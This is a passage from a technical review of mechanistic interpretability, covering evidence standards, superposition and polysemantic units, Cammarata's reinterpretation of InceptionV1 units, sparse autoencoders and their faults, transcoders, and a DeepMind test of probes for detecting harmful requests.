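where *a* is the unit's activation, *w* is the vector it writes to the residual stream, and *d* is the direction of the layer's whole output, scaled to length 1. They average this over many inputs from one domain, such as mathematics, and lower the ranking of units whose contributions vary a lot. Then they suppress the top units and test the model on other domains as well. In models with 4 to 32 billion weights, this did more domain-specific damage than suppressing units chosen by gradient-based methods.

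### Standards of evidence

By 2026, several groups had proposed general standards for testing explanations. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate three questions that are often merged under a single label: what information is present, whether the network uses it, and what computation it is used for. Ablating a unit can show that the network uses the information without showing what computation it is used for. They recommend stating what operation a unit is supposed to perform and predicting which later quantities should change, and which should not, when the unit is altered.

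Barez and colleagues propose five criteria: whether importance scores match the measured effects of interventions, how much of a behaviour the explanation covers, whether the result is stable across random seeds and small changes, whether the parts really cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation. For the fourth, they define

necessity = 1 − *M*(ablated) / *M*(original)

where *M* is performance on the behaviour. A matching score for sufficiency measures the performance that remains when everything except the chosen parts is replaced with reference values. They recommend comparing both with the results for random sets of parts of the same size.

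The choice of *M* can change the conclusion. In the ski-resort experiment, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, which gives a necessity of only 0.34. But guessing would give 50%, so the network lost 27.9 of its 31.4 percentage points above chance. Using accuracy above chance as *M* gives a necessity of 0.89.

Combining several tests into one number can hide a failure. Bocini averages scores for selectivity, causal effect, robustness to altered images and human recognition with equal weights. The average separated the ten CLIP units better than selectivity alone. But a unit with perfect scores on three tests and no causal effect would still get 0.75, so it is better to report the four scores separately.

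*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for tests that an explanation could fail. If an explanation still appears to hold after someone randomises the network's weights, it can't be describing what the network learned. The paper also recommends that researchers publish their thresholds and ablation settings, and that they first try their methods on networks with known mechanisms.

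Current practice falls short of these standards. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, on whether their results are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction, and finds that none meets all three criteria. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten papers that made causal claims and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind those claims. Lin and Liu ask researchers to name the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if they were false. In the experiment with years, one assumption is that the swapped units have enough influence to change the answer. If they don't, a failed swap is weak evidence about whether they represent the year.

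## Why do some units respond to seemingly unrelated things?

No single label fits some units, even after careful testing. The best-known example is unit 55 in mixed4e, one of InceptionV1's later layers. *Zoom In* described it as responding to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic because it seems to have several unrelated meanings. A circuit that contains one is hard to interpret because a later unit receives the same number whether the picture shows a cat or a car.

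*Zoom In* also described a unit in mixed4c that clearly detected cars, responding to windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, though, the car feature seemed to spread across a set of units that otherwise responded to dogs. Olah and Cammarata, who found this circuit in 2019, thought the network was storing the car feature in the dog units so that later units could recover it.

For example, suppose three units respond to different views of dogs. A dog usually activates only one or two of them, but a car activates all three. A later unit that adds the three activations and a bias of −2.5 then outputs zero for a dog and 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 for a car. The network can detect cars without a car unit in the intermediate layer, as long as dogs and cars rarely appear together.

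This circuit introduced the idea of superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

### More features than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on invented data to find out whether superposition happens at all. Each input *x* is a list of *n* features. A feature is zero with probability *S*, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild it:

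*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction that represents one feature. To read a feature back, the network multiplies *h* by the same direction and adds a bias. Training minimises the loss

*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. Let *W* = [1, −1] and *b* = 0. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, *h* = 1 and the readings are 1 and −1. ReLU turns the −1 into zero, so both readings are correct. They are also correct if only the second feature is active. If both features have a value of 1, they cancel, and both readings are zero.

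Without the ReLU, the reading of −1 would remain as an error. A linear network with *m* dimensions never gains by representing more than *m* features, so it keeps the *m* most important and drops the rest. The network with a ReLU does the same when every feature is always active. As the features become sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, it starts to represent extra ones, first in opposite pairs like the one above and then in more complicated arrangements.

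### Five features in two dimensions

One of these arrangements is a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two dimensions on five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, and the features' directions ended up evenly spaced, 72 degrees apart.

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose each direction has length 1, the bias is zero and every active feature has a value of 1. One feature's effect on another's reading is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for 72 degrees and −0.81 for 144 degrees. The readings after ReLU are:

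| Active features | A (0°) | B (72°) | C (144°) | D (216°) | E (288°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, its neighbours B and E wrongly read 0.31. This error, called interference, is small enough that A still stands out. When A and C are both active, each lowers the other's reading by 0.81, to 0.19. B is absent, but A and C each add 0.31 to its reading, so it reads 0.62, the highest of the five. If all five are active, their directions cancel completely.

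The alternative is to give A and B a dimension each and ignore C, D and E. When a single feature is active, the squared error is then 0 for A or B and 1 for C, D or E, an average of 0.6. The pentagon's error is 2 × 0.31² ≈ 0.19. But when all five features are active, the pentagon does worse, with an error of 5 compared with 3 for the alternative.

So the better arrangement depends on how often features are active together. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, exactly one is active in about 20% of inputs, and two or more in about 2%. If each is active half the time, two or more are active in 81% of inputs. Superposition therefore works better when features are sparse, because two or more are rarely active at once. The trained networks also used a slightly negative bias to reduce interference, and made the directions a little longer to compensate for the bias.

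The problem is worse in two dimensions than it would be in a large model. In a space with 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.01. But the errors add up, so a hundred active features would typically disturb the reading of another by about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1.

Elhage and colleagues also measured what share of a dimension each feature gets:

*D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

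Here *W*ᵢ is the feature's direction and *Ŵ*ᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. For the pentagon, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) ≈ 0.4 dimensions per feature, so the five features share two dimensions equally. In an opposite pair, each feature gets half a dimension.

Which features share a unit depends partly on how often they occur together. When features tended to occur together, the networks gave them perpendicular directions if there was room, and otherwise placed them close together. If there was too little room even for that, a network merged them and represented only their combination. Features that never occurred together tended to interfere with each other. Cat faces and car fronts seldom appear in the same photograph, so under this theory they are good candidates for sharing a unit.

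In the networks described so far, no nonlinear function acts on *h*, so *h* is more like a transformer's residual stream than a row of units. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another version with a ReLU on each element of *h*. Many units then represented one feature each, and others represented several. As the features became sparser, more units represented several. They also trained networks to compute the absolute value of every input. This normally takes two units per number, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), but with sparse inputs the networks could use the same units for several numbers. The researchers concluded that superposition is real in at least some networks, but said it was very unclear how much of their findings would carry over to ordinary networks.

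### An observation and an explanation

Polysemanticity is something researchers observe: a unit responds to things that seem unrelated. Superposition is one explanation for it, and there are others.

A layer may have enough dimensions for all its features and still not represent each one with its own unit. Suppose two units represent two features, *a* and *b*, as (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2. Both units respond to both features, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates the features. In superposition, there are more features than axes, so no rotation can give each feature its own axis.

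A unit may also compute an intermediate quantity that makes sense only as part of a larger calculation. One way to multiply two numbers is

*xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4

A network can approximate each square with a few ReLU units. Some of those units respond only to a sum, so they are active when either *x* or *y* is large and appear to respond to two separate things.

The unit may instead track one thing that the researcher doesn't recognise. Someone who had never heard of entropy might find a unit that responds both to gases heating up and to two gases mixing, and conclude that it was polysemantic. The methods can also mislead, as when clocks dominated the photographs that most strongly activated unit 379, which turned out to respond to curves.

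"Feature" may also be the wrong concept. Superposition assumes that each feature has a direction, and that moving further along it means more of the same feature. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, added together, steered towards an unrelated one. These vectors came from a search for this behaviour, so they show that it is possible but not how common it is. Still, they make it risky to count a model's features by counting directions.

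### A V shape and a pose

In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that both of *Zoom In*'s famous examples were misread. Cammarata calls the essay's thesis a working hypothesis.

高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how Cammarata's team re-examined the cat-and-car unit. They adjusted feature visualization to keep the optimisation close to the activations that real images produce. They also studied separately what makes the unit's sum strongly positive and what makes it strongly negative.

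The positive pole responded to V shapes: the pointed face of a fox, the tapered front of a car, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat. The negative pole responded to round things, such as balls, wheels and round faces. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so later layers can't use this unit to tell a wheel from a blank wall. But the negative pole still gives researchers a second clue to what the weights measure. Both lists fit "pointed rather than round", not "cat or car".

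On this account, the old pictures misled people because of the training data. ImageNet contains many photographs of cats and dogs, so an optimiser maximising activation tends to add whiskers and fur.

The new explanation is plausible, but it also has to account for the cat legs. Its evidence is pictures that suggest a V shape, and the same kind of evidence once suggested cats and cars. Drawings would test the explanation better, as they did for the curve detectors. Researchers could vary the angle of a plain V and check whether the activation rises and falls as predicted. They could also compare the unit's responses to cat faces drawn with pointed and with rounded outlines.

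The dog units have been reinterpreted similarly and seem to detect whether an object is symmetrical and directly facing the camera. Dogs in ImageNet often fit this description, and there are far more of them than cars, so the optimiser kept producing dogs. A car seen from the front activates these units for the same reason a dog does. Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace gradients through the circuit and ablate parts of it, and found that the pose signal continues into separate circuits for classifying cars and dogs.

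This second reinterpretation weakens the original argument more. If the network had stored the car among the dog units, some later unit should recover it from their joint activity, as in the example with the bias of −2.5. According to Cammarata, no later unit does this. Cammarata adds that this was the only such circuit *Zoom In* showed, and reports not having seen another or knowing of one in print. Six years is a long time for a supposedly general phenomenon to go without a second published example of this kind. Still, losing one example removes evidence for superposition without showing that it never occurs.

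### Recursive generalization

Some of the mixed units in Cammarata's essay turn out to have one simple description, like "V shape". For many others, Cammarata proposes a process called recursive generalization, in which a unit starts responding during training to something related to what it already detects, then to something related to that, much as a branch grows smaller branches.

In the clearest example, a unit in a language model detected "iy". It grew to also detect "diy", which contains those letters, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the unit polysemantic. 高 gives an example from vision, in which a unit for fields of yellow rapeseed flowers spreads along several paths to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

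Under superposition, many groupings of features would serve a network almost equally well, so Cammarata argues that knowing which features share a unit would reveal very little. The toy networks suggest a weaker version of this, since they tended to group features that never occur together. Researchers would have to separate the features first, usually with a sparse autoencoder. Under recursive generalization, the grouping would be informative, and researchers could study the units directly.

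The danger is that people can invent a connection between almost any two things, given enough steps, and the path from rapeseed to broccoli is already somewhat strained. One way to check the theory is to look at copies of the network saved during training. If the theory is right, they should show "iy" first, "diy" later and "do it yourself" last. Cammarata reports watching units grow this way, and says the pattern has held everywhere so far. Researchers could also run a control by shuffling the responses of different units, asking people or models to find the connecting path, and counting how often they succeed with lists that have no real connection.

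### What retraining one network can show

Even if both famous examples were errors, InceptionV1's unreadable last layer still needed explaining. An obvious explanation was superposition caused by a shortage of units. Cammarata instead blames architectural faults that made the later layers "overflow", and weak tools that made the result look worse than it was.

The retrained, modernised version is no larger than the original, but its last layer is 99–100% readable. If the original had simply been too small for its task, the new version should have had the same trouble, so this is good evidence that the architecture caused most of the mess in that layer. Cammarata also retrained the original architecture, which again produced messy late layers, and followed the least legible units through training. These units began responding to closely related things, not unrelated ones.

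Cammarata then varied the size of the modernised network over a 300-fold range. All the versions were broadly readable. In smaller ones, a single unit might cover many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate units for particular kinds. In a harsher experiment, Cammarata cut mixed3b, the layer with the curve detectors, from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream to let information bypass it. All ten units were readable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing the ten detectors for separate orientations, and two others responded to circles.

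These results count against the idea that a network with too few units must start combining unrelated things. They are weaker evidence against superposition as Elhage and colleagues described it, because their toy networks also merged features that were common or tended to occur together, and used superposition for sparse ones. The toy model would predict roughly this merging in an early layer, where curves of similar orientation activate many of the same units and the layer mostly responds to things that are common in photographs. A late layer is a better place to look for superposition, because its features, such as particular breeds of dog, are rarer and seldom appear together. The 300-fold range of network sizes is therefore more relevant, since the smaller networks presumably have narrow late layers too.

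A readable label can also be incomplete. Ten units that each respond broadly might still encode finer distinctions in their relative activations, just as three kinds of light receptor let people see many colours. Researchers could test this by training a probe to recover a curve's orientation from all ten activations. If the probe worked, the label "curves and rings" would correctly describe one unit but omit the orientation information that the layer represents across several units.

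Results from ImageNet are also hard to generalise. InceptionV1's last layer has 1,024 units and ImageNet has about 1,000 classes, so the layer has about one unit per class. A language model deals with far more things than it has units in any layer. Cammarata's audit of language models addresses that case separately.

An older result from InceptionV1 suggests the opposite. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that sparse autoencoders found curve detectors at orientations no single unit covers, and split some polysemantic units into parts with more consistent meanings. This isn't conclusive evidence for superposition, because a curve halfway between two units' preferred orientations will partly activate both, and that mixture could look like a separate feature.

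### Who still believes in superposition?

The essay spread widely, and researchers disagreed sharply about it. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports some of the reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the post was little more than a hunch and made the hard problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the post would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. His estimate is about how much people have explained so far. It could be right even if every unit were readable, since a list of what each unit responds to wouldn't explain how billions of weights work together.

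Anthropic's researchers were still treating superposition as real two months before the essay appeared. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) assume that units are polysemantic and study a further problem that would remain even with a perfect set of features. Features in different parts of a transformer affect each other through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to keep them all separate. Two unrelated features can therefore have a strong connection in the weights, like the 0.31 between neighbours in the pentagon. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to see which connections affect its output and which of those help.

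Their evidence is mainly about the residual stream, so one can agree with them about that and still doubt that units are in superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer but not in the hidden units of its MLP layers. The claim covers well-trained models that are close to full capacity, because a model with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

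Linsefors gives four reasons:

1. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The units would receive noisy readings from the stream and add errors of their own.
2. The stream needs compression much more. It has to carry what every earlier layer has written, whereas an MLP layer only needs units for its own computations, and is usually wider than the stream.
3. A model could use some of its capacity to correct the errors, but this probably costs more than it gains.
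4. VPD, a method from Goodfire for splitting a model's parameters into subcomponents, found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are units.

The second reason seems the strongest, because it follows from how a transformer is built. The fourth is the only one based on direct measurement, but it depends on VPD finding every subcomponent. VPD would also give a low count if it missed rare subcomponents or merged several into one.

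The first and third are about drawbacks, and the toy network that computed absolute values shows that these aren't always too great. But apparent examples like this need checking. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* re-examines a toy model that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 units, and did better than it could have by computing 50 of them and ignoring the rest. The model's noisy residual stream had accidentally mixed the inputs into its training targets. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it. The model had learned to exploit the mixing, so it isn't evidence that a network can compute more functions than it has units.

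Linsefors's view also fits Cammarata's results. Cammarata's team found that over 99% of last-layer units were readable in ConvNeXt, which, like other modern image networks, has a residual stream. Features could overlap in the stream while the units that take input from it remain readable.

Language models store more facts than they have MLP units, a common objection that Linsefors also discusses. They would have to use superposition if each fact needed its own unit, but a fact can also be represented by a combination of units. Ten units for colours and ten for shapes can describe a hundred kinds of coloured shape, and each unit still has one meaning. Similarly, a model could derive that Michael Jordan played basketball from separate signals for "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport". Some unit or group of units still has to respond to that combination and not to Michael Phelps, so the remaining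 question is how many combinations a layer can distinguish before its units start to interfere.

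## Do learned features describe a network better than its own units?

Some features may lie along directions that mix many units, even if most units have one clear meaning. The residual stream has largely arbitrary coordinates instead of hidden units. Researchers therefore often train a second network to search for meaningful directions. Since 2023, this network has usually been a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds a model's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Researchers call the dictionary's entries features, although an entry may not match anything the model uses.

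### Rebuilding activations from a dictionary

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector *h* from the model and calculates how active each dictionary entry is:

*z* = ReLU(*E*(*h* − *c*) + *b*)

The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its activation and adds up the results:

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

Each column of *D* is the direction of one entry, and *b* and *c* are biases. The dictionary usually has many more entries than *h* has numbers, so there are endless ways to rebuild *h*. Training favours those with few active entries by minimising

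*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σᵢ *z*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would lower the penalty without making the activations any sparser.

Here is an invented example with three entries in two dimensions. The biases are zero, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and *h* is (−1, −1.73).

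| Entry | Direction | Encoder sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −1 | 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | 2 | 2 |

The decoder multiplies the direction of C by two, which gives *h* apart from rounding. Both coordinates of *h* are nonzero, but a single entry accounts for both.

The penalty also makes the SAE's active entries slightly too weak, a fault called shrinkage. If λ is 0.1 and C has activation *z*, the loss is (2 − *z*)² + 0.1*z*, which is lowest at *z* = 1.95 rather than 2. To avoid shrinkage, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues dropped the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their version, TopK, keeps the *k* largest encoder sums and sets the rest to zero. Another common version, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each entry.

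### From one layer to GPT-4

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic first tried to do without a dictionary by training language models whose hidden units were rarely active together. This should have prevented superposition, but individual units still responded to unrelated things.

To see why, suppose a model has one on-or-off unit and four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the unit is on only in the first situation, the model predicts that word perfectly and has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the unit is on in two of the situations, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the mixed unit gives better predictions. But Cammarata reports readable units in image classifiers, which normally train with the same kind of loss, so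 the example shows that mixing can improve predictions but not how often it does.

The researchers then trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP units. One of these units responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 entries, and the researchers looked most closely at one with 4,096. Some of its entries responded to Arabic script, for example, or to base64, a way of writing binary data as text.

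One author scored units and dictionary entries without knowing which were which, using samples from the whole range of activations. The scale went up to 14 and covered how specific an interpretation was, how confident the author was in it, and how well it fitted both the activations and their effect on the model's predictions. The median unit scored 0, meaning the author couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median sample from a dictionary entry scored 12.

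This big difference rests on one person's judgement of 162 units and entries. An automated test found a smaller gap. Anthropic's model Claude used an explanation of a unit or entry to predict whether that unit or entry would make a particular next token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for entries and 58% for units, where guessing would give 50%. The transformer was also an extreme case, since it had only 512 hidden units to handle text of every kind. The score of 0 is therefore weak evidence about units in larger models.

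A control experiment supports the claim that the dictionary reflects what the model learned. The researchers shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another SAE on its activations. Many of the resulting entries responded to a single token, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others.

Much larger dictionaries followed in 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token. The best-known entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge and, more weakly, to similar bridges and other monuments. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE's training data was all text. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million entries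 on GPT-4.

### Dead, split and absorbed entries

Many entries in large dictionaries never become active. Templeton and colleagues counted an entry as dead if it was inactive on 10 million tokens. In their work, 2% of the smallest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which left about 12 million working entries out of 34 million. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead entries when they did nothing to prevent it. To reduce this, they started the encoder with the same directions as the decoder and added a loss term that trained dead entries to predict whatever the active ones had missed. With these changes, only 7% of their GPT-4 dictionary was dead. Dead entries mostly waste computing power, and this fault is the closest to being solved.

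Entries also split as a dictionary grows. For the one-layer transformer, a dictionary of 512 entries had one for base64, a dictionary of 4,096 had three, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred entries that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. Splitting does little harm if researchers can find all the parts, but it makes it hard to say how many features a model has.

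Absorption is more serious because it makes a label wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose one entry represents "starts with S" and another represents the word "short", with perpendicular directions of length 1. If both have an activation of 1 on "short", the sparsity penalty is 2λ. The SAE can instead point the "short" entry halfway between the two directions and give it an activation of √2, which rebuilds the same vector with a penalty of about 1.41λ. The "starts with S" entry then stays inactive on "short" but still responds to other words that start with S.

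In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Entry 6510 looked like a good detector of words that start with S, but it didn't respond to "short", even though the model could spell the word. Entry 1085 responded instead. Switching off entry 1085 impaired the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other entry. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from entry 1085's direction, switching the entry off had no significant effect.

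Every SAE tested showed absorption, including hundreds that other groups had published. In a simulation with four known features, the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. Many human concepts have this structure (every poodle is a dog, for example), so the problem probably extends well beyond spelling. Anyone using a single entry to detect deception, for instance, would need to check whether more specific entries were activating in its place in some cases.

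### A different dictionary each time

If an SAE recovered the model's true features, retraining it from different random starting weights should give the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the entries of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. The SAEs shared 42% of their entries in Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where each dictionary had 131,000 entries. Even across nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of an average dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

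Some of the unshared entries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored well on new text. The nearest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the model's features.

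Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a partly reassuring explanation. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each entry in one dictionary had a close match in the others. The average was about 75%, with many entries appearing in nearly every dictionary and a smaller group in almost none. (They compared only the decoder directions, and on a different model, so this figure isn't comparable with the 42%.)

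The researchers then removed entries from the reconstruction. Removing stable entries affected both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable entries to account for those being active less often. Unstable entries mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation or parts of words.

Taken together, the unstable entries in different dictionaries covered roughly the same part of the activation space, even though their individual directions differed. In three dimensions, for example, one SAE might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might learn (2, 2, 1)/3, (−2, 1, 2)/3 and (1, −2, 2)/3. No direction in the first set has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the second, so no entry counts as shared, but both sets can describe every point in the space. The overlap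 in coverage supports the reliability of the method as a whole, but the difference in directions is still a problem for anyone who names a single unstable entry.

### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE never rebuilds activations perfectly. The three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet each accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so up to 35% was missing. The missing part matters if the model uses it, which researchers can test by running the model with the reconstruction in place of the original activations.

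The results depend heavily on the choice of comparison. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction of them, the model kept 98.2% of the performance it would lose if the activations were all set to zero. But zeroing the residual stream ruins a model, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. They preferred to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 did with the reconstruction, which was 10% of what went into GPT-4. A dictionary that scores well on the first measure can therefore still lose much of what made the model better than its predecessors.

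Low reconstruction error isn't enough either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible activation vector, so it would rebuild each one perfectly with a single active entry but explain nothing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading types of SAE on synthetic data whose true features were known. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation. Real activations may have a different structure, but this is a strong reason not to judge a dictionary by its reconstruction error.

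### Imitating a layer's computation

An SAE trained on the output of an MLP layer describes what came out of the layer, but not how the layer produced it. A transcoder takes the layer's input and learns to predict its output:

*z* = ReLU(*E* *h*_in + *b*)

*ĥ*_out = *Dz* + *c*

*L* = ‖*h*_out − *ĥ*_out‖² + λ Σᵢ *z*ᵢ

A transcoder's formulas are almost the same as an SAE's, but its target is different. A transcoder is in effect a much wider MLP layer in which few units are active at once. Its entries have input and output weights just as MLP units do, so researchers can trace connections between entries in different layers. For this reason, Barez and colleagues recommend transcoders over SAEs for MLP layers.

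A cross-layer transcoder lets each entry contribute to the output of its own MLP layer and every later one. A feature that persists through ten layers then needs one entry instead of ten, which simplifies the circuit. Attribution graphs use these entries.

Transcoders learn only to match a layer's output, so they may compute it differently from the layer itself. Their errors also accumulate across layers. When researchers replaced every MLP layer in an 18-layer transformer with a cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same for only about half of the prompts. Attribution graphs correct these errors by adding back the difference between the original and replacement outputs at each layer, separately for each prompt. With the attention weights also fixed, the replacement then reproduces the model's activations exactly. But the corrections guarantee that match, so it isn't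 evidence that the learned features capture the model's computation.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

By 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind had spent years on SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs helped with the practical task of detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including disguised ones. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with disguises that the classifiers hadn't seen. Some of these prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

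They expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier limited to a few meaningful entries should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data than an ordinary linear probe, which uses the whole activation vector. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A classifier based on the best single entry couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 entries could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The SAE's reconstruction also lacked some of the relevant information, since a linear probe trained on it scored 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

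The team shifted away from basic SAE research and suggested that the field had put too much effort into it. Other results contributed to this decision. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE classifiers on a wide range of datasets and found that simpler methods could match their apparent advantages. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they recall that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong alternative to compare with.

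One reply is that the test suited probes, which learn from labelled examples of what they have to detect, while an SAE has to find it without labels. This is a fair point about familiar prompts, but the researchers had chosen unfamiliar ones because they expected SAEs to have the advantage there. Smith and colleagues themselves suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple concept inside the model, in which case even a perfect SAE might have no feature for it. But people who monitor models care about concepts like this one, so a method that can't isolate them is less useful whatever the reason.

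Researchers had also reported successes. A study at Anthropic found that SAE classifiers had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology when they could use each entry's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes that gather information from the whole prompt can do as well. They also list earlier work in which SAEs helped to remove bias from a classifier and to stop a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns for text). Each of these studies examined one example in detail, and some compared SAEs with weak alternatives.

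### Principal components in AlexNet

Principal component analysis is another alternative to units, much simpler than a learned dictionary, and it needs no second network. It finds the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are a rotation of the layer's axes, so there are no more of them than the layer has units.

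*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared the most important principal components of AlexNet with its most important units. The components strongly affected the network's output and accounted for more of the variation in its activations than the units did. People also found the components significantly easier to interpret.

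The first result was almost certain in advance, because no other set of perpendicular directions of the same size can account for more variation than the leading principal components. The user study is more informative. Its result and that of the rotation test in *Network Dissection*, where rotating AlexNet's axes at random made them match far fewer concepts, can both be true if units are better than random directions but worse than well-chosen ones, such as principal components, which are chosen to fit the activations. The comparison covers only a few leading components and one network from 2012. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 suggests that the readability of units depends strongly on the architecture, so the result may not hold for newer classifiers.

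### Splitting the weights

SAEs and principal components describe activations without accounting for what the network does with them. Suppose a network processes colour and shape separately, and its pictures show red or blue squares and circles. An SAE could learn a dictionary of four entries, "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", with two active for each picture. It could also learn "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle", with only one active for each picture. The second dictionary is the same size and sparser, so training would tend to produce it, even though the network never combines colour with shape.

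This may not matter to someone who only wants to know which concepts the activations contain. It does matter for explaining the computation, which is why some researchers split the network's weights instead. In parameter decomposition, they write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

*W* = Σ꜀ *u*꜀*v*꜀ᵀ

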